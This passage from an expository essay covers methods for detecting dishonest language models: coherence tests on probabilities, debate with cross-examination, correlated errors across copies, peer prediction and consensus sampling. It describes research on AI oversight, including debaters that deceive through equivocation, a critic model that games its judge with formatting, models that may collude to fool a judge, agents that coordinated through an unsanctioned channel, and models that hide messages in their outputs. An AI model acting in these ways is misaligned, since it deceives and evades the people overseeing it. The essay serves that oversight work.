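Coherence can still be useful in training. In preliminary experiments, Qiu and colleagues found that measures based on coherence indicated truthfulness better than asking a language model to judge the answers. Also rewarding accuracy would favour resolving inconsistencies honestly on questions that someone can check. Developers would have to rely on that honesty carrying over to the other questions, and Friedl and colleagues proved that feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee this.

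### Do models have credences at all?

A model can be dishonest only if it has beliefs to misreport. Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence using its probabilities of answering yes or no. In Li and colleagues' test, Qwen3.8-27B often favoured "no" for both a statement and its negation, but the percentages it wrote out were more coherent. If the definition is right, the model's credences contradicted each other and its written percentages misreported them, although nothing suggests it was trying to deceive. It may be more natural to conclude that these yes-or-no probabilities are not credences.

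Ren and colleagues define belief by behaviour, as an answer that stays the same across related questions when nothing pushes the model to lie. They also point to evidence of internal "world models", which the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein have discussed as a possible basis for belief. For example, a network trained on moves from the board game Othello internally represents the state of the board. But someone can accept that models have beliefs without accepting that consistency is the way to find them. Levinstein, writing with Herrmann, argued that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a probe has identified truth.

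In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) measure how well a belief holds up alongside a model's other beliefs. A model may support "Oslo is in Norway" as strongly as "Paris is in France", but its belief about Oslo is less secure if it also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. They train a probe on labelled statements to estimate how strongly a model supports each one, both alone and on the assumption that another is true. To measure a belief's *stability*, they have the model assume, one at a time, statements it does not reject. Stability is the share of these assumptions under which support for the belief stays above a threshold. If it does so under 88 of 100 assumptions, the belief's stability is 0.88.

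The researchers checked the probe's probabilities in pairs across 12 models and found them nearly coherent. The median distance from the nearest coherent set was between 0.015 and 0.062, depending on the subject. The researchers then repeatedly challenged the models in conversation. Among beliefs with similar probabilities, the less stable ones shifted more on average in 83% of the model-subject combinations. This is better evidence for credences than coherence alone, because the measurements predict behaviour the probe was not trained on.

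This result does not settle whether the credences are the model's own or those of people in general. The statements were about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words, where what is true and what people generally accept are nearly always the same. A probe trained on them could be measuring how widely accepted a claim is, and it would probably also be harder to argue a model out of widely accepted claims. Distinguishing the two possibilities would require statements that most people accept but that the model has good grounds to reject.

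## Questioning separate copies: cross-examination

False answers are harder to keep consistent when they come from separate copies of a model. Researchers first worked out how to use this in *debate*, a method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check. Two systems argue for different answers, and a judge who may know much less than either of them picks the winner. Researchers hope the debaters will break a hard question into claims small enough for the judge to check.

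### A copy that has not heard the rest of the debate

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, describe tests at OpenAI in which people played the debaters. One argued honestly for the right answer to a tricky physics question and the other argued for a wrong one. The dishonest debater could often avoid refutation by using a phrase in two senses. In a question about an iceberg floating in a tub with an air bubble inside it, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement does increase if "the iceberg" means only the ice, but that does not make the tub overflow. If the term includes the air, the displacement stays the same. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest one chose the meaning that protected it, and explaining the trick took more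 space than the rules allowed.

*Cross-examination* forces the dishonest debater to settle on a meaning. The debate runs as follows:

1. Both debaters write a short argument of two to four claims, then add objections to each other's arguments.
2. Each debater concedes or disputes the objections to its own argument. One disputed objection becomes the topic of the next round.
3. At any point, a debater can ask about something the opponent wrote earlier. The question goes to a copy of the opponent as it was just after writing that text.
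4. The copy answers without knowing which part of the argument later came under attack.
5. The debater can ask several times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show the judge.
6. When no disputed objections remain, or the rounds run out, the judge decides the last, narrow dispute. Whoever wins it wins the debate.

Suppose a debater claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are only four. It counts three up to 5 (2, 3 and 5) and two "between 5 and 10" (5 and 7), counting 5 twice. The honest debater asks a copy of the first debater whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says no, the second count is wrong. If it says yes, the two ranges overlap and the counts can't be added. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

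Questioning copies also makes debate more powerful in theory. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the original form of debate can lead a judge with limited time to the right answer for any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory. Cross-examination extends this to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are far too long for the judge to read. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a version for debaters with realistic limits. One debater writes out a whole computation, the other points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that step. The paper notes that a second copy of a language model is unnecessary, since deleting the earlier messages from the model's context has the same effect.

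The same paper applies debate to stated probabilities. Suppose a debater reviewing studies of caffeine and learning says there is a 75% chance that a human rater would find a clear flaw in one of them. If the opponent objects, several raters look at the study, and the debater wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%. This tests the probability against people's judgments, not just against the model's other answers.

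Letting a debater choose which answer to show would be a mistake in a coherence test. If an honest model gives a careless answer 5% of the time, ten questions will produce at least one such answer about 40% of the time. A tester who reported only the worst answer would often accuse an honest model of contradicting itself because of a careless answer.

### What later debate experiments found

Barnes and colleagues thought that cross-examination helped in practice, but they based this on a few examples rather than measured success rates. They also had to approximate the procedure, because nobody can copy a human debater. One substitute was to replay the debate from an earlier point whenever an answer surprised the opponent.

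Later in 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described a problem that cross-examination doesn't solve. A dishonest debater can build a long argument with an error that neither side can locate. Questioning a copy doesn't help, because the copy doesn't know where the error is either. The honest debater may be sure that claims A and B are not both true, but have no idea which is false. Giving each claim a probability of 0.50 doesn't express this, because the probability that both are true could still be anything from 0 to 0.50. Barnes and Christiano therefore had debaters state probabilities that depended on earlier answers, such as 0.50 for A, and 0 for B if A is true.

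They also had to change how they rewarded debaters. If an event has a 98% chance of happening, a debater who says 99.99% will look better than an honest one in 98% of cases. A logarithmic scoring rule removes this advantage by penalizing the exaggeration so heavily in the other 2% that the exaggerator scores about 0.09 lower per question on average.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses probabilities to deal with hidden errors in arguments. One system, the prover, splits its argument into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. The prover must then pick a claim and label its probability as too high or too low. If neither system can find the error, the prover can't do this reliably, so the flawed argument fails. Some correct arguments also fail, because their conclusions would change if the probabilities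 of the smaller claims shifted slightly.

Experiments with language models have measured the effect of debate as a whole, so they give little evidence of how much the questioning of copies would add. Their results are mixed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, summarises experiments from 2024 in which debate did not significantly outperform asking the weaker judge directly, unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate about code and logic problems helped in three of five combinations of models. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Removing the later rounds made no measurable difference, and a single independent critique provided most of the benefit.

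The judge also matters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) adjusts for what judges believed before the debate, since a judge may already know the answer. Without that adjustment, accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40% with GPT-5.2 as judge but fell from 85.26% to 78.95% with Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall could be due to chance.

Training models through debate has shown more promise. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained one model to solve maths problems and another to criticise its solutions before an AI judge. This closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. But the critic also learned to sway the judge with bold type and capital letters, and the researchers had to limit the length of its criticism. They warn that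 already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge.

### Asking follow-up questions or repeating the same one

Cross-examination can also expose ordinary factual errors. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) had one model question another about a claim it had made. For example, a model claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner asks who the god of marriage is and whether Hera has any connection with marriage. The model answers that the god is Hymenaeus and that Hera is the goddess of marriage, so the examiner rejects the original claim.

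The examiner writes questions about the claim, asks follow-up questions until it has no more or reaches a limit, and then decides whether the claim is correct. The examiner and the model it questions can be the same model with different instructions. The table shows the results when ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) examined each of its own claims three times and the majority decision was used. For comparison, the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it was sure.

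| Source of the questions | False claims caught by "Are you sure?" | False claims caught by cross-examination | Rejected claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 25.2% | 75.8% | 86.6% |
| TriviaQA | 17.9% | 80.8% | 84.5% |
| Natural Questions | 29.1% | 76.1% | 82.3% |
| PopQA | 35.7% | 84.0% | 87.0% |

These rates probably don't apply to newer models, which make different mistakes, but the reason for the failures still matters. The researchers read 96 of the examinations. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the model had given other false answers too. They suggest that it had learned a set of false facts that agreed with one another.

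Unlike the copies in debate, the model being questioned can see its original claim and earlier answers, so it can defend them.

A cheaper approach is to ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, generates several responses to the same prompt and checks whether they support the original one. *Semantic entropy* first groups answers that mean the same thing, so "Hera" and "It was Hera" count as one answer. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the entropy is

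−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy is 0.80 if seven of ten answers name Hera, two Hymenaeus and one Aphrodite, and 0 if all ten name Hera, even though Hera is the wrong answer. Disagreement can reveal that a model is guessing, but there is none when the model repeats the same mistake or the same lie. Newer methods of this kind have the same limit. Matta and colleagues also found that the agreement among 16 answers could be inconsistent between related questions.

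### Do lying suspects contradict each other?

Police usually interview suspects separately. In *Partners in crime*, Granhag, Strömwall and Jonsson (2003) found that lying pairs were more consistent with each other than truthful pairs, although many people assume that liars interviewed separately will contradict each other. They tested ten pairs who had a true alibi and ten who had invented one, and interrogated each person twice.

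Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla (2016), in *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*, review this and later studies and report that lying pairs are often at least as consistent as truthful ones. The usual explanation is that liars agree on a simple story and repeat it, while truthful people reconstruct what happened from memory, adding some details and losing others. Treating agreement as a sign of honesty therefore leads to many mistakes. When Strömwall, Granhag and Jonsson (2003), in *Deception among pairs*, asked 120 students to judge ten truthful and ten lying pairs, the students' accuracy was modest. Vernham and colleagues give an accuracy range of 52.5% to 70% for judgments of adult pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

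Questions that liars do not expect work better. *Outsmarting the Liars* (Vrij, Leal and colleagues, 2009) compared pairs who had eaten lunch together in a restaurant with pairs who only pretended they had. An interviewer saw each person alone and began with questions that a liar would prepare for, then asked about the timing of events and where things were in the restaurant, and finally asked for a drawing of its layout. The lying pairs agreed as often as the truthful pairs on the expected questions, but less often on the unexpected ones. Agreement on the unexpected questions could be used to classify up to 80% of the liars and truth-tellers correctly, and the drawings were especially useful.

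Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018), in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, found that interviewers who asked unexpected questions still did no better than chance at spotting lies. This is compatible with the result from Vrij and colleagues, who compared two people's answers systematically, while Parkhouse and Ormerod's interviewers relied on their own impressions. A test of a language model's probabilities is closer to the systematic comparison, since a computer can score the answers.

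A single suspect may also contradict themselves when the interviewer makes it hard to repeat a story. In *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, researchers interviewed people repeatedly without warning them of the next interview, left a long gap between interviews, and asked for quick answers to specific questions. Under these conditions, liars were less consistent than truth-tellers. Surprisingly, contradictions about minor details identified liars no better than contradictions about the main events, so an unexpected question doesn't need to be about a minor detail.

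Agreement between copies of a language model is weaker evidence than agreement between people. Two people who falsely claim to have had lunch together have to invent the position of the door separately, and will probably put it in different places. Copies of a model learned the same things in training, so they may invent the same answer without agreeing on it beforehand.

### A protocol for probabilities

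The debate rules and the interview studies suggest how to question copies of a model about probabilities:

1. Define the events precisely and write down the facts that every copy will receive. "The project overruns" might mean that its final cost is more than 10% above the approved budget.
2. Prepare questions that connect the events in several ways, including some that a model would be unlikely to prepare for.
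3. Give each copy one question, with the same facts and the same role.
4. Write several versions of each question, and vary the order of the facts and of any answer options.
5. Turn off saved memories and shared notes, and let no copy see another's answer.
6. Decide in advance how many times to ask each question, and keep all the answers.
7. Average the answers to each question, then search for a Dutch book against the whole set.
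8. Compare some of the answers with records or outcomes that the model did not supply.

Varying the wording and repeating the questions lets a tester separate lasting contradictions from noise. A test with six questions, three wordings of each and five copies per wording needs 90 sessions. Every wording of every question should get the same number of copies. Otherwise, a wording that raises the stated probabilities could appear more often with one event than with another, and create a contradiction unrelated to the model's beliefs about the events.

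Keeping the copies apart preserves the disagreement the test is meant to measure. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) studied groups of models that judged whether code was correct and then debated their judgments. One round of debate removed nearly all the disagreement, but most of the agreement would have formed even if the models had seen nothing from each other. Agreement after discussion is therefore poor evidence that the answers are reliable.

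### A project that may overrun

Suppose a model believes that a project has a 20% chance of overrunning. It also believes that a supplier has a 30% chance of being late, and that the chance of an overrun is 40% if the supplier is late and 11.4% if not. These beliefs are consistent, because 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.114 is 0.20 after rounding. The table shows what separate copies would answer if they reported these beliefs, if they lowered only the 20% figure, and if they also lowered every other chance of an overrun tenfold.

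| Question | Honest answers | Only the main answer lowered | All overrun chances lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the project overrun? | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Will the supplier be late? | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| If the supplier is late, will it overrun? | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| If the supplier is on time, will it overrun? | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.0114 |
| Will the supplier be late and the project overrun? | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
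| Will the supplier be on time and the project overrun? | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| Chance of an overrun implied by the other answers | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Lowering only the main answer is easy to detect. "Late and overrun" would have a probability of 0.12 while an overrun of any kind had only 0.02, which is inconsistent because the second includes the first. A bettor could buy a third of a contract on an overrun and sell a third of a contract on each of the two ways it could happen, late (0.12) or on time (0.08). The payouts would cancel, leaving a guaranteed profit of (0.12 + 0.08 − 0.02)/3, or 0.06. Repeating the main question would never reveal the inconsistency, because every copy would answer 0.02.

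In the last column, the answers agree and no bet can guarantee a profit. A tester might still expose the lie by asking an unexpected question, such as how likely it is that the supplier was late if the project does not overrun. The model's real beliefs imply 0.18/0.80, or 0.225, while the false answers imply 0.288/0.98, or 0.294. If the copies have only learned to lower the chance of an overrun, they may answer 0.225. Combined with the false answers, that implies a 23% chance that the supplier will be late, instead of the 30% they stated. This gap of about 7 percentage points is larger than the average gap Potash found for any of his seven models, though the tester would have to repeat the questions to rule out noise.

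Some unexpected questions don't reveal a lie. If the tester asks for the probability that the supplier was late given that the project overran, the answer is 0.60 in both cases, because lowering every chance of an overrun by the same factor leaves the ratio unchanged (0.12/0.20 = 0.012/0.02). It therefore helps to work out beforehand which questions a particular lie would affect.

If every copy starts from the same false belief about overruns and reasons correctly from it, all the answers will agree, including 0.294 for the unexpected question, so the tester needs outside facts. Suppose two of ten similar projects overran. If the projects are comparable and independent, that record is about twenty times as likely with a 20% chance of overrunning as with a 2% chance. This would be strong evidence that 2% is too low, but would not show whether the model was lying or mistaken.

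## What a large group of instances adds

If one copy of a model reasons from a false belief, a hundred copies will probably reason from the same one. Asking more copies shows more precisely what the model tends to answer, but it helps less in finding the correct answer when the copies often make the same mistakes.

### Why a hundred copies are not a hundred witnesses

Suppose n forecasters make errors of the same typical size, with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of their average error is then

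σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If r is zero, this is σ²/n, so a hundred forecasters cut the variance to a hundredth. If r is above zero, the forecasters share part of the error, and averaging cannot remove that part. The group then does only as well as a smaller number of independent forecasters, which is its *effective number*:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation r | 10 copies count as | 100 copies count as | Limit for any number of copies |
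|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The last row may be the realistic one for copies of one model. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions that ask for a rough estimate of a quantity. They measured errors in powers of ten. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 copies were equivalent to 1.10 independent ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced the typical error by only 1.7%. If each model's answers had been scattered around the truth on every question, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

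On any given question, the copies' answers varied independently around the model's average answer, but that average was often far from the truth. If the true figure is one million and a model's answers centre on ten million, the average across a hundred copies will also be about ten million. Most of these models were small, so the exact figures may not apply to frontier models.

A coherence test is less affected, because it compares a model's average answers with one another rather than with the truth. For that purpose, a hundred copies can provide a hundred independent measurements, unless the copies all repeat the same answer.

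Agreement among copies is also a poor sign that they are right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 answers to the same question. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of the sets, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those sets. Answers from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often but were slightly more accurate.

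### Different models share mistakes too

Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at questions that two models both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

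Three studies measured r between models on other tasks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used probes to read true-or-false verdicts from the activations of 15 open models.

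| Study | Answers compared | Average r | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Estimates from different models | 0.59 | 30 count as 1.65 |
| Kohli | Judgments about sentences | 0.39 | 9 count as 2.2 |
| Spiro | Forecasts | 0.77 | 3 count as 1.2 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Verdicts, same model family | 0.36 | 2 count as 1.5 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Verdicts, different families | 0.26 | 2 count as 1.6 |

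When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. By the same measure, panels of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. This comparison favours people, because the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

Spiro's correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors probably overstates how many mistakes they share, because an error is defined as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who both give heads a 50% chance on every toss of a fair coin make no mistake, but by this definition their errors have a correlation of 1. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which suggests that the models do share more mistakes than people do, but part of the 0.77 comes from chance outcomes that would affect any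 good forecaster.

In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation but hardly changed how often two models accepted the same false claim (8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% within families). That rate also depends on how accurate each model is. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, both will accept the same 4% even if their errors are independent.

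A majority vote can do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Other ways of combining answers can do better. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a formula fitted to differences in the models' errors beat every individual model on 94 forecasting questions, though a prediction market did better than the formula. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that Grok 4 was the hardest model to replace in a group of forecasters. It ranked third in accuracy, but its forecasts were the least like the others'.

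A coherence check can expose some shared errors without anyone knowing the right answers. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72, they must share an error, as Gorbett and colleagues point out. Suppose they both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they both accept the true claim as well. The check proves 6 shared errors. In the other 4, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so the check can't distinguish their answers from correct ones. On three of the datasets that Gorbett and colleagues used, 8% to 37% of what two models both accepted was false, and the check could prove only 2% to 11%.

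### Matching answers without communicating

Copies may also match on questions that have no right answer. If two people can win a prize by naming the same number from 1 to 100, they often say 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices *focal points*. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on games like this, including 28 multiple-choice questions that researchers had earlier asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham.

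They measured the chance that two randomly chosen respondents gave the same answer. If mⱼ of n respondents choose option j, this is

Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

If seven of ten copies choose the first of three options, two the second and one the third, the share of pairs that agree is (42 + 2 + 0)/90, or 0.49. Random choices would give about 0.33.

When simply told to pick an answer, the models matched one another more often than people did. When told to coordinate with an unseen partner, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious choice often depended on culture. Asking for the most culturally relevant option raised the models' performance to human level or above. Models from the same family matched more often, but longer reasoning did not help. GPT-OSS-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose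 the first option in a shuffled list.

The result for simple picking matters most for questioning copies, because it suggests that they can invent the same detail without planning to. Coherence is harder to achieve this way. Copies succeed in the games by giving identical answers to one question, but a coherent lie requires answers to different questions to fit together. If all the copies tended to answer 70%, their answers would match, but they would give 70% to both an event and its opposite, when the two probabilities should add up to 100%.

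Isolation can also fail. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board.

### Disagreement is not incoherence

When copies give different answers, each may still be coherent:

| Source of the answers | P(A) | P(A and B) | Conjunction rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Obeyed |
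| Copy 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Obeyed |
| P(A) from copy 1, P(A and B) from copy 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Broken |
| Average of the two copies | 0.40 | 0.30 | Obeyed |

The average obeys the rule because the average of two probability distributions is itself a distribution.

Asking one question per session can produce the mixture in the third row. Suppose half of a model's sessions would answer like copy 1 and half like copy 2. A tester who takes one answer to each question will pair 0.30 with 0.40 a quarter of the time and record a violation, even though each session would have answered both questions coherently. With many sessions per question, the averages approach 0.40 and 0.30 and the violation disappears. If the averages still break the rule, disagreement between coherent sessions cannot explain the violation.

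Averaging answers across copies can make conditional probabilities inconsistent, even when each copy's own answers are consistent. Suppose one copy gives 0.10 to A and 0.10 to "B given A", and another gives 0.90 to both. Their answers imply probabilities of 0.01 and 0.81 for "A and B", which average 0.41, but multiplying the average answers gives 0.50 × 0.50, or 0.25. When copies disagree widely, it is therefore safer to ask each one for the probability of "A and B" directly.

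Medians can cause the same problem. Suppose three copies each give 0.60 to a different candidate and 0.20 to the other two. Each copy's answers sum to 1, but the median for each candidate is 0.20, so the medians sum to only 0.60. Medians are useful for limiting the effect of an occasional careless answer, but a tester who uses them should check any apparent contradiction against the averages.

### Fitting one distribution to conflicting answers

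If the averages are still incoherent, a researcher can replace them with the nearest coherent set of probabilities. Hess and Levine choose a measure of distance, add up the distances between the stated probabilities and a candidate coherent set, and find the set with the smallest total. They prove that only one set has the smallest total for each measure in a broad class.

The result depends on the measure. One option is the squared difference. Another is the *binary KL divergence*, which for a stated probability q and a replacement p is

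p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose one of three candidates must win, but the stated probabilities sum to 1.20:

| Candidate | Stated | Nearest by squared difference | Nearest by binary KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.533 | 0.521 |
| Second | 0.40 | 0.333 | 0.326 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.133 | 0.153 |

Using squared difference subtracts the same amount from each answer, which cuts the weakest candidate's probability by a third. Using KL divergence lowers each answer's log-odds by the same amount, so it changes small probabilities less.

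Predd and colleagues proved that some coherent set always scores better, and their theorem also gives a minimum for the improvement. With squared differences, the improvement is at least the sum of the squared changes to the probabilities, which here is 3 × 0.067², or about 0.013. The minimum is therefore larger for more incoherent answers.

The same method combines several estimates of one event. If two copies estimate 0.10 and 0.50, using the KL divergence averages their log-odds and gives 0.25. Swapping p and q in the formula gives the ordinary average, 0.30. Hess and Levine justify the ordinary average for experts who each report a frequency from the same number of independent trials. Copies of one model don't base their answers on separate trials, so this argument does not establish which average to use for them.

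Researchers have also used coherence to weight human forecasters. They ask each person about several related events, measure how far the answers are from the nearest coherent set, and give more weight to people whose answers are closer. Suppose one person gives an event 0.60 and its opposite 0.40, and another gives them 0.30 and 0.90. The second person's nearest coherent pair is 0.20 and 0.80. Averaging 0.60 and 0.20 equally gives the event 0.40, but counting the first person three times as much gives it 0.50.

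The same weighting might help with a group of different models, since several studies have found that more coherent models tend to forecast better. It would help little with copies of one model, because they differ mainly by chance. The weighting also requires coherence tests that a forecaster cannot pass by always answering 0.50.

### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Weighting takes the answers as given, whereas *peer prediction* is designed to reward honest answers more than dishonest ones, even when nobody can check them. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) analyses a version that uses one respondent's answer to predict another's, and rewards the first respondent according to how good the prediction is. In this version, honesty is each respondent's best strategy as long as the others are honest.

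Suppose two reviewers separately check programs for security flaws, and each finds a flaw in half of them. When one finds a flaw, the other does too 80% of the time. When one finds none, the other finds a flaw 20% of the time. The scheme therefore treats a report of "flaw" as a prediction that the other reviewer has an 80% chance of reporting one, and scores that prediction with the logarithmic rule, where higher is better.

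| What the reviewers do | Expected score |
|---|---|
| The first finds a flaw and reports it, and the second is honest | −0.50 |
| The first finds a flaw and denies it, and the second is honest | −1.33 |
| Both always report "flaw" without looking | −0.22 |

If one reviewer is honest, the other earns a higher reward by being honest than by lying. But both earn the most if they always say "flaw", which gives the tester no information. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) notes that early schemes had this weakness. Kong and Schoenebeck showed how to change the rewards so that reviewers earn more from honesty than from any other stable pattern of behaviour.

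*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) evaluates and trains language models with peer prediction, which rewards each answer according to how much it raises the predicted probability of the other answers. In the example, honest reviewers would earn 0.19 on average. If both reviewers always said "flaw" and the predictor knew this, it would already expect "flaw", so the reports would earn nothing. But if the predictor still assumed that the reviewers were honest, each report would earn log(0.80/0.50), or 0.47, and always saying "flaw" would again score higher than honest reporting.

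Other kinds of agreement are harder to exclude. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) rewards the information that one model's answers carry about another's, so constant answers score zero. But two models that both swapped "yes" and "no" would score as high as two honest ones. Reviewers could also report "flaw" for every long program, which would make their reports informative about each other but not about flaws. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* mentions a remedy from earlier work, checking a random fraction of the reports against the truth. Copies of a model probably need such checks more than unrelated reviewers do, because copies are likely to pick up on the same irrelevant features.

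### Consensus sampling

A group can also be useful without voting or averaging. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) compare the probabilities that several models assign to the same output. They do this to guard against harms that nobody can find by inspecting the output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture. A model that hides messages may give its own picture a far higher probability than other models do.

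The user chooses k models, how many of them to treat as safe (s), and a maximum number of attempts (R). The user does not need to identify which models are safe.

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it generate an output.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to that exact output.
3. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all k. Return the output with that probability.
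4. Otherwise, try again. After R failed attempts, abstain by returning nothing.

With three models and s = 2, it treats two outputs very differently:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of two smallest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% |
| Suspicious output | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.598 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.5% |

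The chance that one attempt generates an output and accepts it is the average of all k probabilities multiplied by the acceptance chance. This equals the average of the s smallest probabilities, or 0.001 for the suspicious output. Model 3 cannot raise it, however strongly it favours that output. Over R attempts, the chance is at most R times as large. The same argument covers any set of unsafe outputs, which gives the guarantee:

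risk of returning an unsafe output ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

If each safe model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing something unsafe, ten attempts have at most a one-in-100,000 chance of doing so. Kalai, in a talk also called *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, points out that the guarantee is of little use when the safe models often produce unsafe output. At a 5% failure rate, the upper limit on the risk from ten attempts would be 50%. The guarantee is also of little use if fewer than s models are safe, because the average then includes an unsafe model's risk.

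Always abstaining would be safe, so the method also needs a limit on how often it abstains. Such a limit requires a majority of safe models that often give similar probabilities to the same outputs. The *overlap* of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is at least 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R attempts is at most 0.9ᴿ, which is 35% for ten attempts. Bringing this limit below 1% takes 44 attempts, which also raises the limit on risk to 44 times the safe models' average.

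Overlap is often high for yes-or-no answers but can be very low for long texts, since two good models rarely write the same long text. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that sometimes returns one of the rejected outputs instead of abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues tried consensus sampling on 30 image prompts, with two ordinary sources and one that hid a credit card number in its pictures. Picking a source at random would return a tampered picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one attempt to zero with four. This was an easy case because the tampered source assigned a probability of 1 to its own picture and zero to every other picture.

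Copies of a single model would provide no protection. Given the same prompt, they all assign the same probability to every output, so the method accepts the first one it generates. Different models help if their faults differ. An attacker would have to plant a hidden trigger in more than k − s of them for it to work. The method would still not protect against a flaw that most of the models share.

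Consensus sampling also differs from a coherence test, because it compares different models' probabilities for the same output, while a coherence test compares stated probabilities for related events. If three models all answered "30%" for a rate cut and "35%" for a rate cut with rising unemployment, consensus sampling would return both answers, although the second event can't be more likely than the first, because it handles each question separately. If one model always answered "30%" for the rate cut, another "40%" and the third "50%", consensus sampling would abstain, even if each model's own answers were coherent.
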